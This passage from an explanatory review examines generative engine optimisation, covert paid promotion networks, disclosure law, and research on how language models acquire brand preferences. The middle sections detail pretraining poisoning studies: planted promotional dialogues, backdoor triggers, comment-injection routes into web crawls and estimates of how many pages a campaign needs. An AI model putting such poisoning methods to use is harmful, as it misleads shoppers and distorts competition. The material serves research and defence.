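The companies behind the assistants differ in what they promise to do about such pages. Google relies on the spam policies of its ordinary search, while OpenAI leaves reviews unverified. DeepSeek has gone further. When it opened its own search service to developers on 17 October 2026, it announced that the service filters out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI text. 寻空 (2026), who reports the announcement in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信*, cautions that the filter may not catch everything.

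Two days later, Tang and colleagues began questioning DeepSeek's chatbot, which had the lowest share of network pages under the broad definition. The filter may partly explain this, but there is no earlier measurement for comparison, the announcement concerned the developer service rather than the chatbot, and DeepSeek still named the network's clients in 36% of answers.

### The case for GEO

Marketers can reasonably reply that an assistant can recommend only products it has information about. Suppose a small company makes the quietest vacuum on the market but publishes the noise level only in a scanned manual. Putting the figure in plain text on the product page, with a link to the laboratory report, would help both the company and buyers who want a quiet vacuum. Wen and colleagues count this as benign GEO.

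Small firms may have the most to gain from assistants that weigh product specifications, especially newcomers with good products and small advertising budgets. In two examples from Wen and colleagues, ordinary search results for moisturising skincare and gaming chairs favoured sponsored products, premium brands or strong sales, while an AI assistant put more weight on ingredients and lumbar support. Two examples are weak evidence, however, and the brand-swap experiments of Pfrommer and Chu show that models can rely heavily on familiar names.

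This argument justifies making true facts easy to find, but not posting the same ranking through dozens of accounts that pose as news outlets. Even if each sentence is accurate, the repetition makes one seller's opinion look like a consensus. The argument also doesn't justify guaranteeing a place in the top three, because a vendor who guarantees that to any client isn't relying on the product's merits.

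### What sellers must disclose

China's Advertising Law requires that consumers be able to recognise advertising, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabelled online content that promotes goods. By this standard, an unlabelled paid article is covert advertising even if it is accurate. Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, has called GEO a form of "stealth advertising" that may break the existing law, according to The Star. At the time of the March broadcast, China had no rule specifically for GEO services, and selling them was legal.

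The US Federal Trade Commission expects paid advertisements to carry a clear label such as "Ad" or "Sponsored". Its rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, also bars companies from passing off a website they control as a source of independent reviews of a category that includes their own products. A list in which a company ranks its own product may well comply if it appears under the company's logo, but probably would not if the company published it on an anonymous "review" site.

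The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear to the consumer. A 2019 amendment also bans fake consumer reviews and requires search services to disclose payments for higher rankings. The disclosure requirement seems to fit GEO poorly, because the client pays a publisher or an agency, not the assistant's operator.

All these rules were written for people who read the page itself. A seller can comply fully by labeling an article "Sponsored", but an assistant can still use the article's claims without passing on the label. The rules are also difficult to enforce, because one client's articles can come from nearly 200 accounts and the client may not know how its agency distributes them.

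### Labels on answers

In a 2026 position paper, Wen and colleagues propose that an assistant add a marker to its answer when a page supporting a key claim has a commercial tie to the product. To avoid false accusations, only unambiguous signs would trigger the marker, such as affiliate links, machine-readable sponsorship tags or structured funding data.

Critics object that such labels will sometimes be wrong, and that they make readers trust a claim less whether or not it is true. Wen and colleagues respond by setting a high threshold for labelling and adding a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false.

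But the high bar creates a problem they don't resolve, because the signs they list come mostly from publishers who already disclose sponsorship. The accounts that Tang and colleagues found would carry no sponsorship tag, so their articles would appear in the answer without a warning, while an honest sponsored review would get one. Wen and colleagues worry that sellers who hide their motives outperform those who advertise openly, and such a label could widen the gap.

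They also want platforms to demote covert promoters, which would help if platforms could identify them. Coordination between accounts is the most promising sign, but a rule that accepted five of seven ordinary accounts is too unreliable for publicly calling someone's article an advertisement. An assistant could use the same signal more safely by counting a cluster of near-identical articles as one source, as Tang and colleagues suggest. A mistake would then somewhat reduce an honest writer's influence without damaging their reputation.

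Wen and colleagues also propose letting users see alternative evidence that the assistant retrieved independently for the same question, since citations don't show the sources it passed over. Small changes in wording can also affect which websites an assistant cites. The team asked seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions in two slightly different wordings. The set of cited websites changed for 13% of the questions on GPT-4o, 83% on GPT-5.4 and all of them on the three Gemini models. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, since the team reports no comparison with repeats of the same wording. Still, a shopper who rephrases a question and gets the same recommendation from different websites has some further support for it, unless the same agency wrote for both sets of websites.

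## Promotional text in pretraining data

The articles that paid networks publish can also influence an assistant through its training data, even if its searches never return them.

Belief manipulation means adding training text that makes a model favour one entity over another in every conversation. A vacuum maker, for example, would want the model to favour its vacuum whenever anyone asks for a recommendation. Most research on poisoned training data instead concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase, such as a rare string of characters. An attacker can set off the behaviour at will, while other users notice nothing. Backdoors are of little use to the vacuum maker because shoppers won't type a secret phrase.

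Using poisoned pages to make a model favor one product is probably harder than using them to make it respond to a rare trigger phrase. The phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned pages. With a product such as a vacuum, the model also trains on everything else on the web about vacuums, which can offset the praise.

### HP against Epson

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the first test of whether belief manipulation in pretraining survives later training stages. They chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and randomly picked which product in each pair to promote. They also used 50 factual comparisons, promoting the false answer in each. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two answers, one favouring each side. The team put 40 of the questions into the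 training data as short dialogues in which an assistant always favours the promoted side, and kept the other 10 for testing.

The team trained five models from scratch, with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. The dialogues made up 0.1% of the tokens. The team then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both on clean data. A model counted as manipulated on a test question if it gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the two brand names swapped. One such sentence praised HP's ink efficiency over Epson's.

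After both stages, the poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the promoted side, for products as well as facts. The team counts any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence, so the result doesn't mean the models favoured the promoted brand every time. The effect also appeared in free text in at least some cases. Before the later stages, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about high-volume printing in favour of HP, citing its wider range of printers. After the later stages, a model of the same size answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas to support the claim.

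The 100 pairs apparently split the poisoned data evenly, which leaves about 0.001% of the corpus for each. That is still a million tokens per pair, built from only 40 questions, so each dialogue must have appeared hundreds of times. Deduplication would have removed many of these copies. Zhang and colleagues expected such fluent English to get past most filters, but they didn't test this because they put the dialogues straight into the corpus. They tried lower rates only for a backdoor that produces gibberish. It persisted at 0.001% of all tokens, but that figure can't be applied to brands.

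### From a comment box to the corpus

In July 2026, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would reach a training corpus. They studied a route open to almost anyone, the comments under articles and blog posts. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

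P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

Each of the last two applies only to pages that passed the stage before.

A page counts as injectable if it has comments. The team's software found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public web archive.

Text counts as captured if it remains after a program converts the page to plain text and removes menus and other clutter. To avoid posting on live sites, the team replaced existing comments in the saved pages with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The new text was captured in 71.9% of cases.

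Filters from Dolma 3, an open training corpus, kept only 5.5% of the remaining pages. Rules about length, repetition, symbols and blocked web addresses first kept 28.8% of the remaining pages. A check for English then kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

Because these filters assess whole pages, whether a comment survives depends mainly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often (7.2%). Having GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds to help them survive did not significantly increase the survival rate. The filters also don't check whether claims are true, and a comment stating that gravity doesn't exist in Australia passed them all.

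The estimate of 0.13% is probably too high for a real campaign. It includes every page with comments, but only about 23% of those in the team's platform survey let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%, if they survive the later stages as often as the others. The sampled pages had also all been crawled already, but a promoter can't be sure that a crawler will return after the comment is posted. Moderators or spam filters may also delete the comment before a crawler returns.

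Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But to reach that volume, someone would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows comments. The two percentages also have different bases, since one is a share of crawled pages and the other a share of what remains after filtering.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. To test this step, the team had GPT-4o mini write Wikipedia-style paraphrases of pages that had passed the filters. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages, compared with 1.2% for gibberish and 6.7% for the trigger phrase of a backdoor. The brand claims survived more often because paraphrasing preserves meaning but discards odd wording.

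Automated advertisements, by contrast, do not get into the pretraining data. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, and advertising networks fill the page's slots only afterwards. Of more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When 10,000 pages were loaded in a full browser, most slots held an advertisement, but usually in an embedded frame, a separate document whose words don't become part of the page. The few slots with text in the page itself held Google's automatic topic links or stray program code.

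This finding excludes sponsored articles, affiliate links and advertisements that the publisher places itself. The paid articles that Tang and colleagues traced are ordinary pages, so a crawler would capture them. How likely they are to pass the filters is unknown, because each would be judged on its own quality rather than together with someone else's writing on the same page.

### What the comments did to the models

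To measure the effect on a model, Graf and colleagues put promotional texts directly into training data. They used three of the earlier pairs (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna) and wrote 60 questions with favourable answers for each. Forty of these were for training and 20 for the test, which again compared the probabilities of two opposing answers. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, then applied supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) with no promotional text.

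The clean models chose the promoted brand in 51% to 57% of comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points the promotional text added to that rate when it was formatted as a user-assistant dialogue. The percentages in the headings are shares of pretraining tokens.

| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.01% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.01% | After tuning, 0.1% |
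|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the effect was clear at every model size. Tuning removed most of it, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect, the 709-million-parameter model kept 4% and the largest kept 14%. The remaining effect in the two largest models could be noise, because it does not grow steadily with the dose and each average covers only three brand pairs.

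Text without dialogue labels did worse still. Promoters would look conspicuous if they posted comments marked "User" and "Assistant", so the team also tried the labels "Q" and "A" and no labels at all. Before tuning, all three formats added 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% rate. Afterwards they diverged:

| Model size | User/Assistant | Q/A | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150M | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
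| 260M | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709M | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3B | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

The unlabelled text is closest to what sellers publish, and its effect disappeared in the two largest models. Rewriting would make planted text more like the unlabelled text, since only 34.3% of paraphrased pages kept the question-and-answer layout. But even the unlabelled texts consisted of a question and its answer, so the experiment didn't cover ordinary product articles.

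Instruction tuning may not solve the problem for large models, since Zhang and colleagues still found a bias at up to 7 billion parameters, even after DPO. Their results may not conflict with those of Graf's team, because a difference of two or three points would also count as persistence. The two teams also tuned their models on different conversations, and Zhang's dialogues imitated the chat formats of five existing assistants. Graf's team did not include a DPO stage, which could matter because Parikh (2026) found in *How Language Models Learn Taste* that DPO by itself shifts which brands models pick.

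Neither experiment measured recommendations the way shoppers usually get them. Every test question named two brands and compared two prepared answers. When someone just asks for a quiet vacuum, the model has to come up with the promoted brand itself and rank it against all the others it could recommend. A preference of a few points between two named brands might not show up in that answer, or it might determine which brand comes first when the options are close. No published study has tested this. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than those behind today's assistants.

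### A count or a rate

How much text a promoter needs depends on whether the effect follows the number of planted pages or their share of the corpus. A larger corpus offers protection only if the share matters, in which case every page a developer adds weakens the effect.

The best-known evidence that poisoning takes a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of model size, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, including planted documents in which gibberish follows a trigger phrase. Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

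Graf and colleagues combine this number with their own estimate that each attempt has a 0.13% chance of getting a page into the corpus. At that rate, getting 250 pages in takes about 190,000 attempts, but the promoter would post only about 6,300 times because 97% of randomly chosen pages have no comments.

There are good reasons to doubt that 250 comments would make a model promote a vacuum. The documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Those documents also taught a simple reaction to a phrase with no other meaning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this reaction survives later training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. More complex behaviour does seem to need more data, at least sometimes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 2,500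 documents in 100 billion tokens left a backdoor that worked on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training.

Suppose instead that a campaign needs 0.001% of the corpus, the lowest rate in Graf's experiments. In a trillion-token corpus, that is 10 million tokens, or 200,000 surviving comments of 50 tokens each. At 0.13% per attempt, the promoter would have to attempt roughly 150 million pages. No paper includes this calculation, which assumes that Graf's rate holds for a corpus about 20 times larger than any in those experiments.

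Graf's results allow a partial check. Because the larger models trained on more text, the 709-million-parameter model saw about 11 times as much promotional text as the 65-million-parameter model at the same rate. At a rate of 0.001%, the larger model gained 11.1 points before tuning and the smaller one gained 3.0. At 0.01%, the smaller model gained 9.5 points from about 270,000 promotional tokens, roughly the number the larger model saw at 0.001%. The match is looser for the 1.3-billion and 150-million models, which gained 11.2 and 16.0 points from somewhat over half a million promotional tokens each. Before tuning, then, the amount of promotional text predicts the effect better than its share does. However, larger models may learn more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

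That suggests a middle case. The table compares all three, using Graf's inclusion estimate and 50 tokens per comment.

| What the campaign needs | Surviving comments | Pages to try | Comments posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, as for the gibberish backdoor | 250 | 190,000 | 6,300 |
| 270,000 tokens, which moved two of Graf's untuned models by about 10 points | 5,400 | 4 million | 140,000 |
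| 0.001% of a trillion tokens | 200,000 | 150 million | 5 million |

A small firm with commenting software could run the first campaign. The third would be hard to hide from the companies that filter blog spam, and it would have to be ten times larger for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Tuning also reduced the effect to only a few points in Graf's larger models.

The effect of planted text may also depend mainly on its share of the text about the same subject, rather than its share of the whole corpus. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about the same facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% false statements, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% it was above 55%. This fits the idea that planted text competes with other text on its subject,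 but the training run had a fixed length, so adding false statements meant removing true ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their proportion.

If so, how hard it is to promote a product depends on how much people have already written about it. HP would have to outweigh decades of discussion of Epson printers, while the maker of a new kind of vacuum filter might have to outweigh only a few hundred pages. All the brands in these experiments were famous, so nobody knows whether an obscure brand is easier to promote or is still mentioned too rarely for the model to recall it.

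### Persuasive text from the real web

These experiments used only promotional text written for the purpose. No published study appears to have trained a model on a real promotional corpus, such as articles from a paid network, and the closest substitute is government news.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state scripts or selects. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had evidently spread by copying, which is also how paid networks distribute their articles.

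To test the effect of scripted news, researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on it and then gave the model ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 news documents, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less than scripted news did. Real persuasive writing can therefore shift a fairly large model's answers in a way that later training doesn't undo.

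The model had seen little Chinese before it was trained on the news in one block near the end of its training, so its exposure was far more concentrated than any seller could arrange. Sellers also lack a state's power to censor opposing views, so a vacuum maker can't delete reviews of its rivals' products. Even so, Waight and colleagues argue that the same mechanism applies to companies and other institutions that can make large amounts of text easily available.

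No one has measured how much of a typical training corpus is promotional. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, a language with little text online. Promotional text could similarly have the most influence in smaller languages, where a few thousand articles would make up a larger part of what is written about a product.

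## Brand preferences that models learn without an attacker

Models can also come to prefer some brands when nobody has planted training text for them. This preference can mean three different things, and a vacuum maker could test for each. It could ask a model to list vacuum brands and see whether the model recalls its name. It could show the model ten listings and see whether the model favours a familiar name. Or it could ask which brand the model would choose and see whether the model rates its brand best. A brand that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

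### Counting names in the training text

The simplest explanation of a learned preference is that a model favours the brands that appear most often in its training text. Checking this requires access to that text, which most companies keep private. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, a family of models with a public training corpus. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appear in the corpus's 7.4 trillion tokens. They then repeatedly asked OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B which of two entities was more popular, and ranked the entities from the answers.

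For products, this ranking had a correlation with the counts of 0.65 on the smaller model and 0.72 on the larger one. The team randomly sampled 5,000 products but kept only the 200 that appear most often and the 200 that appear least often. Well-known products are easy to tell from obscure ones, which helps explain the high correlations. Among the 200 most frequent products, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.43.

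Models pick up how much people write about a product. But the question was about popularity, and a model could know that Nike is the most popular running shoe brand and still recommend another.

### A known name among identical products

Chu and Hou tested the effect of brand recognition in their first experiment (June 2026). Each trial listed ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One came from a real brand (CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD) and nine from invented brands. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while random picks would have chosen it in about 67.

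The models could favor a brand that they didn't easily recall. When Chu and Hou asked them in Chinese for the top five sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the lists, yet the models chose it every time when its rivals were invented brands.

This dominance largely disappeared once the products differed. In a test with two products, the models chose the real brand only 3.0% of the time when the invented brand had better specifications. In a test of smaller differences, an advantage of a tenth of a star raised the invented brand's win rate from 6.0% to 64.3%. Chu and Hou estimated the break-even point at 0.075 stars by drawing a straight line between those two results, but they tested nothing in between. The 64.3% is an average across models that differed widely. With the same advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 83% on Gemini 3 Flash and 22% on Claude.

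Chu and Hou also calculate that the brand explains only 1.2% of the variation in rank, compared with 82.4% for the specifications. These figures understate how much the brand matters between similar products, because the calculation covers products with high, medium and low specifications, and the high ones ranked first and the low ones last almost regardless of brand. With medium specifications, a real brand had an average rank of 1.50 out of ten and an invented one 5.62. Competing products in a shop usually resemble each other more than the best and worst products in this test did.

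Because every rival was invented, the models may have been avoiding unfamiliar names instead of favouring CeraVe. Chu and Hou argue against this because a small advantage was enough to overcome the effect, but a mild bias against unfamiliar names would be just as easy to overcome. Chu and Hou also point out that Anker cables were harder to displace than Duracell batteries. With a slightly better rating, an invented brand beat Anker 43.4% of the time and Duracell 67.3%. The gap suggests that more than a fixed penalty for unfamiliar names is involved, although cables and batteries may differ in other ways. A better test would also compare real brands, some better known than others.

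### The same page under five names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran such a test in November. They chose 24 Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, and collected five real product pages for each. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Perplexity's Sonar ranked the five pages with web search switched off. The team picked one page because it usually ranked near the middle, and changed only the names in its text.

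| Brand on the page | Product name on the page | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Its own | 3.21 |
| Its own | Invented | 3.35 |
| A better-known real brand | Invented | 3.41 |
| A less-known real brand | Invented | 3.46 |
| Invented | Invented | 3.65 |

Replacing both names with invented ones lowered the page's ranking by an average of 0.44 places. The gap between the better-known and the less-known brand was only 0.05 places and could be due to chance, even though the better-known brand was at least four times as popular. Being known at all therefore mattered more than being very well known. However, the test didn't include very obscure companies, because even the less-known brands had appeared in assistants' answers to the same questions.

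Rewriting the page did not make up for the disadvantage of an invented brand name. Three GEO rewrites that kept every fact improved the brand's ranking by an average of 0.02 places. In other experiments, the rewrites that helped invented brands had added something to the page, such as a fictitious clinical trial.

Monaco and colleagues call the result a steep barrier to entry. That seems too strong for a difference of less than half a place in a ranking of five, though it could matter to a product on the edge of an assistant's shortlist. Still, the name had an effect even though the five pages described different products. Real product pages differ in many ways that are hard to weigh against each other, so they are probably closer to the medium case in Chu and Hou's test than to one where ratings clearly differ.

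### Which brands come up in open questions

Shoppers often ask open questions without giving the model any listings. Monaco and colleagues also collected 19,200 answers to such questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Sonar. They measured a brand's popularity by how often Italians search for it on Google. The most popular fifth of brands appeared in the answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

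Web search did not reduce this advantage. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. This may be because the model searches for brands it already remembers. In answers about travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, which it wrote before seeing any results, compared with 7% of the least popular brands. But the figures for insurance were 8% and 1%, and in the other two sectors the difference was not significant. The web may also favour popular brands, since 95.5% of GPT-5.5's brand mentions appeared in at least one page it had retrieved.

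How far an answer depends on memory also varies with whether the assistant searches. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, models a brand's visibility as

visibility = match × exposure × selection + prior

The product covers mentions that come through search, which depend on whether the brand's page fits the question, whether the assistant sees the page, and whether the answer then includes the brand. The prior covers all other mentions, including those from memory. In a sample of 90 real prompts, 78.3% of the commercial ones triggered searches. But when Parikh asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend brands in 42 categories, with web search available, the model never searched.

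Other audits of open questions also found that size or fame helps a brand. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) sorts brands into three tiers by stature, with only 11 brands in the top tier. On the first run, top-tier brands appeared in 73% of answers to category questions that named no brand, middle-tier brands in 44% and bottom-tier brands in 11%.

*Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) tracked 50 brands in five industries. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's sonar-pro answered 250 questions five times each in February 2026 and again in September. Company size correlated with share of recommendations at 0.64 in February and 0.62 in September, but the largest company had the largest share in only two of the five industries. In business software, HubSpot had a larger share than Salesforce, although its revenue was less than a tenth of Salesforce's.

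Recommendations were also spread more evenly across brands than size was. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and higher values mean more concentration, the ten software brands scored 0.81 for size and 0.19 for recommendations. An answer that lists Deloitte, McKinsey and BCG counts fully for all three, whereas each customer's money usually goes to one firm, so the difference doesn't show that the models were correcting for fame.

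Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that develops brand-tracking tools, chose the brands by hand and left out some specialist brands. For 19 questions in the February round, no brand on the list appeared in even half of the answers. For 18 of these, the most frequently named brand was not on the list. Doxy.me, for example, appeared in every answer about offering telehealth, so a small firm can evidently dominate the answers to a narrow question.

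The original version of the map wrongly put EY far ahead in consulting because the program counted the letters "ey" in words such as "they" and "key". Correcting the count reduced EY's appearances from 2,912 answers to 437 and moved it to sixth place. The results supported none of the five original hypotheses.

### Large brands that models leave out

Audits that start from the brands in the answers can't find the ones that are missing. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, drew most of their list from market data, then added brands that had come up in trial runs. In September 2026 they reported results for 82 brands of cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each answered the same simple request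 40 times per category without web search. The team scored each brand by its mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/r

Here n is the number of lists and r is the brand's position in each. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, and a list without the brand as 0.

Many large brands scored exactly 0, including Black+Decker and Craftsman drills, L.L.Bean jackets, and Braun and Philips coffee makers. Each list had room for only five of the roughly 16 brands in its category, so some had to be left out. But the models sometimes favored lesser-known brands over better-known ones. Disney Cruise Line hardly ever appeared, while Viking did well despite scoring much lower on how readily buyers think of it.

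Malthouse and colleagues compared the scores with five measures of each brand's visibility. Google search interest was the best predictor, followed by online conversation. Advertising spending correlated positively with the scores on its own, but added almost nothing once the team included the other measures. Advertising may still matter, because if an advertisement makes people search for a brand, a statistical model that includes both measures will attribute the effect to the searches. The data are also correlational, so good products might cause both the searches and the recommendations.

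Malthouse and colleagues conclude there is little evidence of popularity bias, which seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from how they define popularity. Malthouse and colleagues used a survey measure that was available mainly for leading brands and, for drills, dated from 2022. Monaco and colleagues used Google searches, which are also the strongest predictor in Malthouse and colleagues' data.

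A follow-up test shows that models can learn about a brand but often leave it out of their recommendations when a request is worded in an ordinary way. When the requests described a realistic buyer, such as a hobbyist who builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35.4% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5.4%. When the requests used language from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 88.5%.

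The language of a request can also change which brands a model names. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that a model that favoured global suppliers when asked in English named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. That test used a search interface, so the local names may have come from retrieved pages. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that assistants favour American companies and other US entities, though DeepSeek does so less strongly. The paper suggests that English-language, US-centred training data is the main cause, but did not test this.

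### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

The strongest evidence against a simple frequency explanation comes from Parikh (October 2026), who asked 102 models about 42 categories in several ways. For example, Parikh asked models to name, choose or recommend a running shoe brand in separate prompts. In a longer version, the model first gave recommendations and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

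| Request | Categories where the models' most common answer changed | Answers that matched the brand the model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | – | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 of 42 | 31% |

Most models named Nike but picked Brooks. Models also switched from Chrome to Firefox, from Walmart to Aldi, and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Many of the picks have a specialist following, but few are obscure. Apple laptops and Sony cameras were among them. In the other 16 categories, the models picked the brand they had named.

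The famous brand still appeared in 83% of the recommendation lists that the models gave before picking a brand. When it was on the list, they picked it 37% of the time, slightly more often than the 30% expected from a random draw. Fame helped a brand get onto the list but gave it little advantage in the final choice.

Models' tendency to favor their own developers' products explains only a small part of these brand preferences. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Chrome and Google search less often than other companies' models did.

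### Where in training the pick changes

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh used three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

After pretraining alone, a model can associate one brand with being well known and another with being recommended. Tulu's pretrained model completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, but completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. Counting brand names would miss this difference because it treats a recommendation the same as any other mention.

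For the later stages, Parikh gave each copy a list of three brands and asked which one it would pick. The list included the brand that most of the 102 models name and the one that most of them pick. Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that the model would continue with each brand. The table shows the share for the brand most models pick when compared with the brand most models name, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

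| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during DPO, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Supervised fine-tuning had little effect on this choice. DPO then moved all three models towards the usual pick, and the final stage of reinforcement learning caused little further change.

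The 24-point change is less certain than it seems. When OLMo 3 7B wrote out its picks from lists it had produced itself, the usual pick's share rose only from 34% to 36% during DPO, then reached 42% after reinforcement learning. For the other two models, written picks shifted by 11 and 15 points during DPO. All three models also come from one laboratory and were trained in similar ways, so other companies' models may have acquired the same preferences differently.

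The DPO result is surprising because the preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers from OLMo 3's data for requests for advice in the 26 categories. The usual pick was the first brand named in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The models can hardly have learned to favour Brooks from so few examples, although the search could have missed indirect associations.

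The change also affected choices that didn't involve brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO, while the probability of ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. DPO seems to have taught the models to prefer less obvious answers in general, including for running shoes and browsers.

### Whether the judges passed on their taste

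Parikh suspects this taste comes from the models that decide which answers count as better. For Tulu, GPT-4o rated the answers. A language model judged half of OLMo 3's pairs, and the other half automatically treated an answer from Qwen 3 32B as better than one from a much smaller model. If a judge tends to reward answers that sound discerning, a model trained on its ratings might learn to sound discerning about products that don't appear in the data.

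Parikh tested this conjecture directly only on Tulu. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's pretrained model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice (90% interval 2 to 14). But the test used the current version of GPT-4o, not the 2024 version that had rated the answers. GPT-4o's choices also probably overlap with those of most other models, since the 102 models largely agree. The 8-point move could therefore be part of the general shift, and it doesn't show that Tulu copied its judge in particular.

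In a similar comparison on OLMo, with Qwen 3 32B as the teacher, the changes were −4 and +3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. That doesn't refute the conjecture, because Qwen supplied the preferred answers in only half of the pairs. A stronger test would be to have judges with different brand preferences rate the same pairs, then train a copy of the model on each set of ratings.

### Ties, open questions and forced picks

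The models that Chu and Hou tested always chose the known brand, while those in Parikh's study often moved away from the market leader. Both results can hold because the alternatives were different. Nike or Brooks would probably beat nine invented shoe brands with identical specifications. When a model chooses between Nike and Brooks, both names are familiar, so recognition doesn't decide the choice and the model's associations between brands and good advice can matter more. Monaco and colleagues found a small gap between better-known and less-known real brands, which fits this explanation.

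When a question is open-ended, the model also has to recall a few names, and it tends to produce those that people often discuss in connection with the request. This would explain why Craftsman can go unmentioned despite being famous, while Doxy.me appears in every answer about telehealth.

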